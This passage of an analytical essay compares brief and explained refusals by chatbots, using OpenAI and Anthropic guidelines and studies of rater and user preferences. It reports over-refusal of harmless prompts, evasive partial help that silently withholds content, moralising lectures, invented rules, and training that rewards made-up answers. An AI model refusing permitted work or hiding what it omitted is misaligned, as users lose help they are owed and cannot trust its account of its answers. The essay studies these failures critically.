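Brevity can also spare the user an accusation. A model that explains its objection has to say what is wrong with the request, and if it has misread the request, it will name something the user never had in mind. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user types "legal insider trading" and the model replies that insider trading is illegal and unethical. But a bare refusal would have been just as wrong, and harder to correct, because the objection at least shows the user that the model overlooked the word "legal". Any refusal treats the request as suspect, and leaving out the reason hides what the model suspects. A model can also object to the information without mentioning the person,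 by pointing out that the instructions would work for anyone who had them.

The evidence on moralising is more favourable to brevity. The overtrained models that Bai and colleagues described were harsh towards users, and Ahmed and colleagues found that long refusals and judgemental remarks occurred together in the Claude models. A one-sentence refusal leaves little room for moralising, and a developer can check a length limit far more easily than a limit on tone. Still, a single sentence can be preachy, as OpenAI's own examples of bad refusals show. Since September 2025, OpenAI has asked for a reason and banned preaching in the same rule, so it evidently believes that its models can now give a reason without preaching.

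A shorter refusal makes fewer claims that could be false, such as the invented rule about fruit. If a model describes its own rules correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, three such claims will all be correct only about 86% of the time. But "I can't" is often misleading too, because the model is able to do the task and its developers have trained it not to. OpenAI conceded in 2024 that the phrase leaves users unsure whether the model is unable to do the task or has been trained to refuse it.

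Users can at least challenge a false reason. Someone who is told that drawings of fruit with faces are against the rules can doubt it, look for the rule and report the mistake. OpenAI says one purpose of the Spec is to help people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature". A user who gets only "I can't help with that" has much less to check or report, which makes it harder for developers to find and fix false refusals.

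The main objection to brief refusals is that they don't show an honest user how to rephrase. Suppose the shopkeeper in OpenAI's example had first asked how people get away with shoplifting. A shopkeeper told only "I can't help with that" would not learn that mentioning the shop would have produced a useful answer. The model won't ask either, because the October Spec forbids it to ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse. An experienced chatbot user will probably add context and try again, but a less experienced one may give up.

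A defender of brevity can answer that explaining a refusal would also teach the thief to rephrase. This argument is weak for shoplifting, since OpenAI had already accepted that a thief could pose as a shopkeeper. It is stronger for weapons, where an explanation might reveal something dangerous.

An alternative can sometimes take the place of a reason. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. The approved reply declines without giving a reason, then offers help with appealing an insurer's decision or approaching the hospital's billing department. The user still gets help with the delayed claim and learns which related questions the model will answer. This works only when the model can guess what the user is trying to achieve.

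OpenAI could also argue that its reasons are already public. It promises people transparency about the important rules and reasons behind its models' behaviour, and it keeps that promise mainly through the Spec, which describes when the assistant should not fully comply. But few users will read such a long document, and even those who do may have to guess which rule applied to their request.

OpenAI requires a reason in one situation. If local law forces the assistant to leave out something the Spec would otherwise allow, the assistant must state what type of information it removed and why, without revealing the content. OpenAI also argues that fairness depends on people understanding how and why AI treats them as it does, so that they can question it. That argument applies as much to refusals under OpenAI's own rules as to those a government requires.

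## Telling objection, evasion and lecturing apart

A company that asks for short or explained refusals makes several choices at once. Four questions about a reply help separate them. Does the model admit that it is declining? Does it give a reason? Is the reason, or any other comment, about the request or about the person? Does the model offer anything useful?

| Type of reply | Admits declining? | Gives a reason? | About the request or the person? | Offers anything useful? |
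|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | No | No, or only a pretext | Usually neither | Sometimes |
| Brief refusal | Yes | Little or none | Neither | Sometimes |
| Explained objection | Yes | Yes | The request | Sometimes |
| Lecture | Usually | Often | The person, or moral advice for them | Sometimes |

A brief refusal differs from an evasion because it admits that the model is declining. A reply is a lecture rather than an explained objection if it comments on the user and not just on the requested act. A moral reason can be about the act alone, as in "That would invade your neighbour's privacy", so giving one doesn't by itself make a reply a lecture. If the model adds "You should learn to respect other people's boundaries", the reply becomes a lecture, even though the objection is still sound. A model can add a safer suggestion to any of the four types, so usefulness doesn't distinguish them.

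### OpenAI's approved and rejected replies

In an example in the October 2025 Model Spec, a user asks for the funniest and most original racist jokes. In the reply OpenAI approves, the model says it can't help with racist jokes, adds "I don't write content that insults people based on race or ethnicity", and then supplies some clean jokes. This is an explained objection that also gives the user something useful. In the rejected reply, the model says "I can't in good conscience condone racism", tells the user that kindness to everyone is important, and proposes celebrating diversity instead.

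The approved reply is 18 words long without its clean jokes and the rejected one is 20, so length doesn't explain the difference. Both decline on moral grounds, but the rejected reply is a lecture because it defends the model against an accusation nobody made and teaches the user about kindness. Its alternative is also worse, because it offers a good cause to a user who wanted a joke.

Another pair of examples shows that even a very short refusal can sound judgemental. When a user asks for a graphic sex scene, OpenAI approves "Sorry, I can't write explicit sexual content", followed by a toned-down version of the scene, but rejects "Sorry, I won't engage with content like that" because it might seem judgemental. The rejected sentence gives no reason or advice, so it counts as a brief refusal in the table. Its distaste comes entirely from "won't engage" and "like that", and the four questions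 can miss this kind of tone.

OpenAI is not entirely consistent about condemnation. When a user asks for steps for mailing someone anthrax, written in iambic pentameter, OpenAI approves a refusal in verse that opens "To mail a toxin is a heinous crime" and rejects "I can't help with that." The example is about keeping to a requested format, so OpenAI probably gave little thought to the tone. The verse still counts as an explained objection, because it condemns the act without judging the user's character.

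### Anthropic's paired samples

Bai and colleagues published replies from their earlier assistant beside replies to the same questions from the one they trained with Constitutional AI. The earlier assistant gave the same brief refusal, "I'm sorry. I won't respond", when asked how to steal from a grocery store, why Muslims are terrorists, and how to get rid of homeless people.

The newer assistant's replies are more mixed. In its reply about Muslims, it calls the idea a harmful and inaccurate stereotype and points out that the vast majority of Muslims are peaceful. It adds a general call to reject religious hatred but doesn't comment on the person asking. In its reply about theft, it first objects to the act, explaining that stealing is illegal and hurts store employees. It then says that stealing shows a serious disregard for other people's rights and suggests getting a job, which comes much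 closer to judging the user.

The clearest example of lecturing is a response to the question "Can you trust Asians?" The assistant tells the user to learn about the harms of racism in order to become "an equal opportunity employer and friend", and recommends therapy or other resources if the user struggles with these issues. The user had not mentioned running a business or struggling with anything. The assistant could have rejected the stereotype in one sentence and stopped there.

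These samples are weaker evidence about refusal style than they look. The earlier assistant openly declined in seven of the published pairs, but only one of those seven questions, the one about theft, asks for help with wrongdoing. The others include why prisons are full of Black and Brown people and what the best career path is for a woman, and the newer assistant answered both. That is an improvement, but it comes from refusing less often rather than from explaining refusals better.

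The newer assistant also gave an evasive answer. When asked "Do you have any experiences that make you hate people?", the earlier assistant said it was unable to respond. The newer one told the user that anger towards people who have hurt you is understandable, spoke of deep emotional scars and advised keeping an open mind. It never said whether it had such experiences, so by the table its reply is an evasion, while the earlier assistant's is a brief refusal. One sample doesn't overturn the finding that the newer assistant was "virtually never evasive", but it suggests that a reader looking only for canned phrases would miss some evasions.

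### When partial help counts as evasion

Partial help is harder to classify when the model doesn't say it has left something out. Suppose a user asks for the quantities and temperatures in a hazardous procedure and gets a fluent explanation of the general chemistry. Unlike most evasions, the reply engages with the subject, and everything in it may be true and useful. But the model neither gives the figures nor admits to withholding them, so the user may conclude that it doesn't know them or that they don't matter.

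Such a reply should count as evading the part it leaves out if the user asked for that part and can't tell from the reply that the model withheld it. The first condition is necessary because every answer omits something, and leaving out what nobody requested isn't declining. The second excuses a model that makes clear it is withholding something. In the earlier example of partial help, someone who wants to get into a neighbour's wifi learns that home networks use passwords and encryption. That reply meets both conditions. The user can see that it contains no instructions, but not whether the model withheld them or misunderstood the question.

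OpenAI approves of a milder case, in which a user asks for content that makes a competitor look bad. The model offers to write about the strengths of the user's own product and asks where it does better, without saying that it won't write an attack. This isn't evasion, because the model says what it is prepared to write before writing it, so the user can object. In the rejected reply, "Sorry, I can't help with spreading negative or false information", the model declines more openly but assumes the user has a dishonest aim. For an ambiguous request, a narrower offer can be fairer than a frank refusal. Still, truthful criticism of a competitor is legitimate, and the user may not realise that the model has steered away from it.

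The argument for not telling users what was left out is that they often like partial help, as Zheng and colleagues found, but they may like it partly because they don't know what is missing. Anthropic regards it as deceptive for a model to secretly hold back in an answer, and the blogger thezvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks being open about holding back is a good rule for people too. One short sentence, such as "I've left out the quantities", is enough to turn the chemistry answer into partial help with a brief refusal, and a few more words about why would make it an explained objection.

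### A taxonomy of 2,461 refusals

In August 2026 Li and colleagues published a more formal way of sorting refusals. It comes from pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that studies how people use language in context, and it has three layers:

- The action layer records whether the model complied fully, partly or not at all. The researchers judge this by what the model delivered, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then comply.
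- The rationale layer records whether a refusal gives no reason or appeals to the model's inability, its developer's policy, or ethics and law.
- The wording layer records whether the refusal is explicit or implicit, and which of 11 other features it contains, including apologies, hedges, disapproval and alternatives.

The 200 prompts cover 14 categories of harm. Li and colleagues took 132 from SORRY-Bench, a test set for measuring refusals, and 68 from a collection of real chatbot conversations. Two of the researchers coded 100 replies by hand. The judge model, GPT-5.5, matched their final coding of the reason in 72 of 77 refusals and then coded the full set. When the researchers repeated the exercise with a partly different set of prompts and 13 of the models, the rates for the wording features changed by only about 3 percentage points on average.

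About 90% of the refusals were explicit, with a phrase such as "I can't help with that", and none contained a hedge such as "I don't think I can do this". Current models therefore seldom leave users guessing about whether they will help. Outright evasions must make up less than the remaining 10%, because Li and colleagues count "I don't feel comfortable" and "My guidelines won't allow me to do it" as implicit, although both make clear that the model is declining. However, the researchers coded the wording only of full refusals and left out 120 replies that complied in part, some of which may have omitted things silently.

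An ethical or legal reason appeared in 70% of refusals, but only about 3% had an explanatory preface. Li and colleagues count a preface only when an explanation specific to the request comes before the phrase that refuses. "That network is private, so I can't help" therefore has a preface, while "I can't help, because that network is private" gives the same reason without one.

A reply with no refusing phrase can't have a preface, however much it explains. In one example that Li and colleagues gave the judge model, a user wants to bypass the thermal protection on a commercial coffee roaster, and the responding model strongly advises against it and warns of fire. They code this as a refusal with an ethical reason and no preface. The low rate mostly reflects a habit of declining first and explaining afterwards. It is also a rough figure, because the judge model agreed with the human coders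 much less on prefaces than on reasons. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.55 for prefaces and 0.86 for reasons.

Disapproval was far more common. In 13 of the 16 models, 55% to 91% of refusals presented the request as wrong. The rate was only 4% to 11% for GPT-4o and two Llama models, which mostly used stock refusals without a reason. These rates overstate lecturing, because a calmly stated reason can count as disapproval.

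Two narrower features come closer to the definition of a lecture. A "normative suggestion" recommends a morally better course than the one the user asked about, as in "you should have an honest conversation". Across the 16 models, an average of about 37% of refusals contained one. A "statement of principle" is a general maxim such as "Everyone deserves to be treated with respect", like the line about kindness in OpenAI's rejected reply. The average for these was under 7%, though one version of Qwen3-32B reached 25%. The measured rate of lecturing therefore depends on which feature one counts. The higher figure is less reliable, because when the researchers tried Claude Opus 4.8 as a second judge, it found only 6 of the 20 normative suggestions that the human coders had marked.

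Even under this coding, a refusal can give an ethical reason without expressing disapproval. Li and colleagues give "I can't help with content that humiliates or degrades someone" as an example of an ethical reason, which is almost the same as the sentence OpenAI approved for the racist jokes. Under their rules, a refusal expresses disapproval only if the model calls the request or the user's intent wrong, so naming the kind of content isn't enough.

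### Why disapproval stings

Li and colleagues use politeness theory to explain why the wording matters. The sociologist Erving Goffman used "face" for the self-image that people present to others and want them to respect. The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson later divided it into positive face, the wish for others to value that self-image, and negative face, the wish to act without interference. A face-threatening act puts either at risk. Any refusal threatens both, because it rejects what the user wants and gets in the way of it. If the model also calls the request wrong, it threatens the user's positive face a second time.

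People soften refusals with apologies, hedges and excuses. An excuse such as "I'd love to, but I'm working on Saturday" works because the speaker accepts the blame by citing their own commitments. In an explained objection, the reason for refusing is a problem with the request itself. Findings that explanations soften refusals between people therefore don't automatically apply to a model that explains what is wrong with a request. "I can't" is closer to an excuse, which may be why it sounds gentle even when it is misleading.

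Sympathy can also threaten face. When a user asked where to stab someone to paralyse them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused and encouraged the user to see a mental health professional if they were having thoughts of harming others. This counts as empathy in the coding, but Li and colleagues argue that it treats the request as a sign of mental illness and can feel as judgemental as open criticism. The 2022 assistant's suggestion of therapy has the same problem. A referral suits a user who has described distress. But about 40% of the models' refusals concerning suicide and self-harm still expressed disapproval, although clinical guidance calls for a nonjudgemental attitude.

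Politeness theory can't settle how a model should refuse. It treats suggestions and offers, even helpful ones, as threats to negative face because they steer the user towards something else. Only users can show which of these threats they mind, and Li and colleagues studied replies without testing how anyone reacted to them. It also isn't obvious that a model owes much tact to someone who wants to use a knife to paralyse a person.

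### Where the two norms conflict

The strictest form of brief refusal, in which the model gives no reason, conflicts with every form of explained objection. OpenAI's 2024 fallback and Anthropic's February 2025 system prompt both took this form. A one-sentence refusal can still include a reason. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user demands a yes or no on whether a private person's phone number starts with a 5. The approved reply gives a reason without judging the user: "Sorry, I can't answer that — since either answer could disclose private information."

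The limit does rule out the "hostage negotiator" that Anthropic's researchers had in mind in 2022, because talking a user out of a plan takes more than a sentence. That ideal is also hard to reconcile with a ban on preaching, since it involves advice the user didn't ask for. A model can say what is wrong with the request without preaching.

A model can follow either norm without evading or lecturing. Under both it can also offer an alternative, although a one-sentence limit leaves little room to give the help it offers. The norms then differ only on whether a model that has openly declined should add a clause saying what is wrong with the request.

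## What each norm does to preference labels

Whether a model learns to add that clause depends partly on preference labels, which depend on what a company tells its raters to look for. Anthropic changed its instructions to human raters so that they would prefer an explained objection to an evasive reply. OpenAI wrote its preference for short refusals into rules that a model could check. Ordinary users compare replies without instructions, and they vote against refusals of every kind.

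### Anthropic's new instruction

For the April 2022 assistant, Bai and colleagues let workers decide what counted as harmful. Roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the early data, so the labels reflected the judgement of a small group. These workers picked the more harmful reply, so "I can't answer that" ranked above any reply that gave harmful information. In early trials that asked workers to pick the less harmful reply instead, some found it confusing to reward harmless replies while trying to provoke harmful ones.

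The researchers also discarded every comparison in which the worker expressed only the weakest level of preference. A worker comparing a brief refusal with an explained objection, both harmless, would often have had no strong view about which was more harmful. This rule therefore probably removed many of the pairs that could have taught a model which way of refusing was better.

When Bai and colleagues compared finished models for the Constitutional AI paper that December, they added an instruction for workers to choose the more transparent and thoughtful reply over the more evasive one if both were equally harmless. They used this instruction only in these tests. The older type of assistant was still trained on the old labels, which rewarded the evasive replies that the new raters marked down.

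The harmlessness gap between an assistant trained only to be helpful and one trained to be both helpful and harmless was much smaller in the new tests than in April. Bai and colleagues believe that penalising evasion raised the first assistant's score and lowered the second's. However, three other changes could also have affected the gap. Most of the earlier workers came from Mechanical Turk and Upwork, while a company called Surge AI supplied the new ones. The underlying language models had improved, and the researchers had dropped an early training step.

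In the December tests, the helpful and harmless assistant began to do worse in harmlessness comparisons late in training. Yet it kept getting less harmful on a separate measure that didn't use the new instruction. For this measure, workers had rated from 0 to 4 how far they had succeeded in provoking harm, though they may have used the scale differently from one another. A language model had learned to predict these ratings, and the researchers used it to score 256 replies to each of 64 prompts. So the assistant was apparently becoming safer while doing worse in comparisons, which fits the researchers' suspicion that it was becoming more evasive. A change of workforce since April can't explain the decline, because it happened within the December tests.

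The instruction also makes Constitutional AI harder to judge, because some of its lead in harmlessness may reflect style rather than safety. The same preference for explanations influenced the researchers' test of models as raters. In some of the 217 new comparisons they wrote for the test, the evasive reply was the wrong answer.

An invented example shows how much one instruction can change. Suppose 100 raters compare an evasive reply with an explained objection, and 70 prefer the evasive reply when asked only about harm. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the evasive reply a lead of

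$$\ln\frac{0.70}{0.30} \approx +0.85$$

Now suppose the raters receive the new instruction, and half of those 70 had seen no difference in harm. They switch, which leaves 35 in favour of the evasive reply:

$$\ln\frac{0.35}{0.65} \approx -0.62$$

A reward model trained on the new labels would score the explained objection higher than the brief refusal, even though nobody has changed their mind about which reply is more harmful.

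Reinforcement learning can then turn a modest majority into something close to unanimity. In the April project, the assistant's total reward was

$$r_{\text{total}} = r - \lambda D_{\text{KL}}$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the assistant has moved from its starting behaviour, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for moving. If training continued until no further gain was possible, a score lead of $\Delta$ would multiply the odds of the evasive reply by $e^{\Delta/\lambda}$. With $\lambda = 1$, a lead of 0.85 multiplies the odds by 2.33. An assistant that started with even odds would then give the evasive reply 70% of the time, the same share as the raters who preferred it. But Bai and colleagues set $\lambda$ at 0.001, which makes the exponent about 850, so the assistant would end up always being evasive. Real training stops well short of this point but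 still pushes the assistant towards the majority's choice, and the 30 raters who preferred the explanation could end up with almost no influence on its behaviour.

### OpenAI's rules for a short refusal

OpenAI's researchers made brevity part of their instructions to human annotators. Mu and colleagues asked experienced annotators to collect four replies to each of about 6,700 conversations and rate them from 1 to 7. For a request that called for a firm refusal, a perfect short refusal earned a 7, a wordy or judgemental one earned less, and a reply with forbidden content earned a 1. The instructions did not cover every case. In one experiment, some annotators ranking replies about self-harm favoured those that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users elsewhere.

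Rule-based rewards give much of this work to a model that grades each reply with yes-or-no questions. The grader checks the wording of any refusal, and also whether the reply makes sense, complies with any part of the request, and answers completely and accurately. Rules then rank the possible combinations of answers. In a simplified version, the best reply to a harmful request refuses without judging, a judgemental refusal such as a lecture comes second, and any compliance comes last. For a harmless request, a helpful answer comes first, a less helpful one second, and a refusal last.

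The weighted sum of the grader's answers turns this ranking into a reward:

$$R = r + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

Each $\phi_i$ is a number from the grader, such as its estimate of the probability that a statement is true, and $w_i$ is that number's weight. The weights come from sets of model-written replies whose correct order is already known. For each pair, the penalty is

$$\max(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{worse}} - R_{\text{better}})$$

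so it disappears only when the better reply leads by at least one point. In Bradley–Terry terms, a one-point lead means that about 73% of raters would prefer it.

Suppose the reward model scores a lecture 2.0 and a brief refusal 1.5. The grader gives a 90% probability that the lecture is judgemental and 0% that the brief refusal is. If judgemental language has a weight of −1.5, the lecture's total falls to 0.65 and the brief refusal leads by 0.85. This leaves a penalty of 0.15, so fitting would make the weight slightly more negative. At about −1.67, the lead would reach 1 and the penalty would be zero.

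The size of the weights matters as much as the rules. In one experiment, Mu and colleagues set the weights by hand, from 1 for an ideal reply down to −1 for forbidden content, and the model refused in the ideal style only 2.9% of the time. The figure rose to 67.5% when they multiplied the same weights by ten, and was about 77% with fitted weights. A company can therefore publish a clear rule about refusals and still train a model that rarely follows it, because the rest of the reward outweighs the rule.

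A model trained on the full set of human safety labels learned the short style even better, producing the ideal refusal 94% of the time. But that took thousands of rated conversations, while the researchers hand-labelled only 518 replies to tune the grader. When they cut the human data to the same number, the model produced the ideal refusal only 1.2% of the time, although different annotators had labelled the two sets.

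Old labels can also make a model keep following an old norm. A model trained on outdated safety data never refused in the ideal style, and adding the rule-based reward raised its rate of ideal-style refusals to 75%. Such a reward is useful to a company that repeatedly changes its refusal policy, as both OpenAI and Anthropic have done. The company can adjust the grader and refit the weights, without the new round of human labeling that a change might otherwise require.

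Training with the rules produced fewer false refusals than training on human labels, but more unsafe replies. On 198 harmless prompts from XSTest, a set of questions that sound dangerous, the largest model trained with the rules answered 99.5%, compared with 95.5% for the model trained on human labels. On 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, 96.0% of the rule-trained model's replies were free of unsafe content, compared with 99.8% for the model trained on human labels.

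The figures for refusal style have a weakness similar to that of Anthropic's tests. Mu and colleagues measured style with the same statements they had used to reward it, though on new prompts and with yes-or-no verdicts instead of probabilities. The measurement was reasonably accurate, since the largest grader agreed with their hand labels about 94% of the time, though the smallest agreed only 44% of the time. But it could only show that the model had learned OpenAI's preferred style, and nobody asked users whether they preferred it.

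### Users' votes against refusals

On the website Chatbot Arena, ordinary users type a prompt, see replies from two models, and vote for one or declare a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 single-prompt comparisons from the site. Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand and used them to train a classifier that was about 88% accurate on held-out replies. It separates "ethical" refusals, made because a request is harmful, illegal or inappropriate, from "technical" ones, such as a refusal to give the current gold price for lack of live data.

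Ordinary replies won 36% of their comparisons, technical refusals 16% and ethical refusals 8%. Ethical refusals won 4% of the time against ordinary replies. After Pasch adjusted for the models involved and for the length and relevance of the replies, an ethical refusal still lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points and a technical one by about 21.

An ethical refusal in this study doesn't have to state a moral reason. Pasch's example is "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that request", given to someone who asks how to hack a computer. The category mixes brief refusals with explained objections, so we can't tell from its low win rate which of them users dislike more.

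Refusal length provides some indirect evidence. Among ethical refusals, the win rate rose by 9 points with each standard deviation of length and by 1.6 points with each standard deviation of similarity to the prompt. Pasch takes this as a reason to give context, reasons or alternatives, but a longer refusal may contain any of these or just more apology. The standard deviation of length may also come from all the replies. Most of those are ordinary answers, probably much longer than a refusal, so few refusals would then differ by that much. Length had no clear effect on the win rate of technical refusals, which hints that users weren't simply rewarding more text, although both estimates are imprecise.

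Many of the refusals were probably mistakes. OpenAI's automated moderation tool left 70% of the prompts that drew ethical refusals unflagged, including light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Refusals of unflagged prompts won 7% of the time, compared with 11% for flagged prompts and 15% for those flagged as seeking help with illegal activity. Better wording can do little to make up for refusing a harmless request.

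In users' votes, replies that raised an ethical concern and then helped anyway won 27% of the time against ordinary replies, compared with 4% for ethical refusals. Zheng and colleagues tested different ways of withholding an answer and likewise found that partial help drew the mildest reaction. Votes like these would reward a model for replacing refusals with partial help, whether or not the withheld part was dangerous.

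### Model judges

Companies increasingly use models as raters, and the models' labels differ from users' votes. In a second study, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) gave the same comparisons to GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. The table shows how refusals fared with each judge.

| Refusal | Judge | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | Users | 8% | 51% | 41% |
| Ethical | GPT-4o | 31% | 50% | 19% |
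| Ethical | Llama 3 70B | 27% | 58% | 15% |
| Technical | Users | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Technical | GPT-4o | 27% | 59% | 14% |
| Technical | Llama 3 70B | 24% | 66% | 9% |

Ethical refusals won almost four times as often when GPT-4o judged them as when users did, partly because the models declared far fewer ties. The loss rates are much closer, and GPT-4o's is almost identical to the users'.

The results for technical refusals suggest that the model judges differ from users in more than how often they declare ties. On technical refusals, GPT-4o's tie rate was 25 points lower than users', while its win rate was 11 points higher and its loss rate 13 points higher, allowing for rounding. On ethical refusals, its tie rate was 22 points lower, and the whole difference went to wins. Llama 3 70B was harsher on refusals overall, but most of its lost ties also became wins for ethical refusals and losses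 for technical ones.

After adjusting for length and other features, Pasch found that an ethical refusal reduced a response's chance of winning by 32 percentage points when users judged, 12 when GPT-4o judged and 23 when Llama 3 70B judged. For technical refusals, the reductions were 20, 20 and 29 points. Pasch calls the gap between users and the model judges on ethical refusals a "moderation bias" and suspects that safety training causes it by teaching models to value refusals like their own. The study can't confirm this because it didn't examine how either model was trained.

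A simpler possibility is that users wanted answers to their own questions, while the model judges had nothing at stake. A person reading someone else's request for a phishing email might also prefer the refusal. A researcher could separate the two explanations by having people vote on comparisons from strangers' conversations. If they voted like the models, the gap would come mainly from whether the rater had asked the question, not from whether the rater was human.

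Under either explanation, if model judges reward ethical refusals more than users do, training on the judges' labels will produce more of these refusals, and the increase will register as an improvement on a benchmark that uses similar judges. The judges' preference isn't necessarily an error, since users' votes don't measure harm to other people. But a developer who relies only on model judges may not notice that refusals have become more frequent or more annoying.

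Across all replies, an increase of one standard deviation in length raised the chance of winning by about 11 points with users, 6 with GPT-4o and 14 with Llama 3 70B. These results don't establish that model judges favour long explanations, because one judge rewarded length less than users did and Pasch didn't report how the judges treated refusals with and without a stated reason.

### What a vote leaves out

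Preference labels can also teach a model to answer when it should admit ignorance. In an experiment with 599 people, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed participants a mixture of correct answers, false answers and, in most groups, refusals. The refusals were about missing or conflicting information, not harm. Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then false answers, then refusals, even though they rated the false answers less accurate than the correct ones. Training a model on satisfaction alone would therefore reward it for making up answers.

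Bai and colleagues had seen a similar failure in a reward model in 2022. When a user asked how US presidential elections work, the reward model gave a much higher score to a fluent answer with subtle errors than to "I'm sorry but I don't know the answer." The researchers had written both replies, so neither was typical of what a model would produce. Still, raters judging harm in the same project had favored a very similar sentence, so whether a canned refusal gained or lost depended on which question the raters were answering.

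A single comparison also doesn't measure how people react to repeated refusals. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, explaining a refusal made people more satisfied with it when refusals were rare but not when they were frequent. A rater who sees one refusal at a time may therefore overestimate how much an explanation helps someone whose assistant refuses often.

Users also adapt what they ask. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) model votes from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), assuming that refusals can affect both which AI model people prefer and whether they send risky prompts at all. If people stop asking questions they expect a model to refuse, the votes will undercount those refusals.

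### Training on the reason without the refusal

If the refusals that raters prefer all open with the same stock phrase, a model may learn the phrase better than the reason for refusing. Kim and Kim's experiment suggests how this could cause false refusals, although they trained on example replies, not preference labels. Leaving the stock phrase out of the training refusals raised the share of safe XSTest prompts that Llama-3.1-8B answered from 39% to 71%, but made the model slightly less safe. On four harder safety tests, the model trained on reasons alone was no less safe on average, complying 20% of the time compared with 21% for the one trained on full refusals. Llama answered 80% of the safe prompts when the training reasons named the objectionable act and 66% when they were vaguer, though naming the act also led it to comply with slightly more harmful requests.

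The version that did best on harmless questions also dropped the explicit refusal. Asked how to blow up a house, the model trained on reasons warned that this was illegal and dangerous but never said that it wouldn't help. That doesn't meet Anthropic's current rule that Claude must be open about declining. Putting the stock statement at the end of the refusal keeps the refusal explicit and preserves about two-thirds of the improvement from removing the statement.

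## What each norm does to user trust

A preference label captures only part of what people mean by trusting a model. Studies of how people react to refusals mostly measure three other things: how pleased a person is with a reply (satisfaction), how likely they are to use the model again (willingness to return), and how candid the model seems about what it withholds and why (perceived openness).

Well-placed trust means relying on a model as much as it deserves, which is different from all of these. Someone who trusts a model this way believes its answers about as often as those answers are right, accepts its justified refusals and disputes its mistaken ones. A model that made up an answer to every question could leave people fairly satisfied even though it deserved very little trust.

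### Five replies and two motives

Zheng and colleagues compared the two norms directly. They recruited 480 people in the United States through Prolific, a site for paid online research, and gave each person four chatbots to try. One chatbot dealt with dangerous topics, one with offensive language, one with false information and one with privacy. For each chatbot, participants picked two topics and saw one question about each topic.

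The questions looked harmless, and only the motive the researchers assigned made some of them malicious. Someone asking how to make fire without matches might be a camper learning survival skills or a criminal who wanted to burn evidence. Each participant played four honest roles and four malicious ones, which produced 3,840 rated replies.

GPT-4o had written five replies to each question in advance: a bare refusal, a refusal with a reason, a redirection, partial help and full compliance. For half of the participants, the chatbots answered the honest questions in full and gave one of the other four replies to the malicious ones. For the other half, they did the reverse. Every participant saw each of those four kinds of reply once.

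Participants then rated the reply on seven-point scales for satisfaction, willingness to return, perceived openness, helpfulness, frustration and ethical appropriateness. The table shows the averages implied by the researchers' regression.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Satisfaction | Willingness to return | Perceived openness | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.38 | 5.52 | 5.49 | 5.35 | 2.30 |
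| Partial help | 3.96 | 4.11 | 4.28 | 4.41 | 3.41 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.30 | 2.84 | 3.30 | 4.25 | 4.61 |
| Redirection | 2.59 | 2.78 | 3.24 | 3.58 | 4.57 |
| Bare refusal | 1.70 | 2.07 | 2.51 | 2.72 | 5.15 |

Bare refusals did worst on every measure. Adding a reason raised satisfaction by 0.77 points, willingness to return by 0.79 and perceived openness by 1.53. This recovered 58% of the openness that bare refusals lost compared with full compliance, but only 22% of the satisfaction and 16% of the helpfulness. The smaller recoveries make sense, because the user still doesn't have an answer.

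Partial help recovered about 60% of the loss on all five measures. It raised satisfaction by 2.04 points over a bare refusal, more than two and a half times the gain from giving a reason. It raised helpfulness by nearly four times as much as giving a reason did. The gains from partial help and from giving a reason were close only on perceived openness, at 1.69 and 1.53.

Participants liked full compliance best, even when they were playing a malicious role. They also judged it the most ethically appropriate reply overall. The type of reply explained 22% of the variation in those ethical judgements, while the motive explained well under 1%. A company that trained its model for user satisfaction alone would therefore train it to help people with bad motives.

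The study is limited because the researchers couldn't check whether people stayed in their assigned roles, everyone read single prepared replies, and all the participants lived in one country. The choice of questions may be a bigger limit, since they included how vaccines work and what the benefits of a balanced diet are, and it is hard to think of a good reason for refusing either. Giving a reason might work better when the request is plainly dangerous and the user can see the point of refusing. It might also work worse, because the objection would be more likely to sound like an accusation.

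### Why partial help can seem open

Participants rated partial help as slightly more open than a refusal with a reason, even though partial help in this study never disclosed that it left anything out. People who hadn't noticed the omission had little reason to fault the chatbot for hiding it. The score therefore measures how open a reply seems, and a reply that conceals a refusal can seem more open than one that explains it.

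The concealment also makes it hard to tell why partial help did so well. People may have valued the general information, or they may have been glad not to read "I can't". Redirection, which openly declines before offering something related, scored 1.33 points lower on satisfaction, perhaps because the redirections were less useful or because the opening refusal made people like the rest less. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to test partial help with an added sentence saying what the model had left out. The study didn't include such a reply, which is close to what OpenAI's safe-completion rule calls for.

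One user's account suggests that hidden refusals may become less acceptable as people get used to them. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, surveyed 53 people about refusals in conversations about mental health, then interviewed six users and ten mental health professionals. One user said that replies that quietly steer the conversation elsewhere can seem gentler to newcomers, but that regular users learn to recognise the boilerplate and find it harder to work out what is going on. This user preferred plain refusals because "they're easy to identify".

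One person's opinion is weak evidence, but it suggests that someone who has noticed a model leaving things out might start to doubt its complete answers too. The larger experiment would have missed this effect because participants saw partial help only once, from a chatbot they had just started using.

Automated raters had the opposite preference to the participants. Zheng and colleagues had five reward models and GPT-4o rate the five kinds of reply, and these raters often ranked partial help last among the ways of declining. Several ranked bare refusals first when the user's motive was malicious. Nine chat models given no instruction about style also used partial help less often than other refusals.

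The researchers regard this as a mismatch between training and what users want. However, a reward model isn't obviously wrong to mark down a deliberately vague reply, since vagueness is a fault in most answers. The reward models also disagreed about requests that sounded harmful. Two ranked full compliance first whatever the motive, while others ranked it lower. A company's choice of reward model could therefore affect which norm its assistant learns, even if the company didn't consider refusals when choosing.

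### Refusals that admit ignorance

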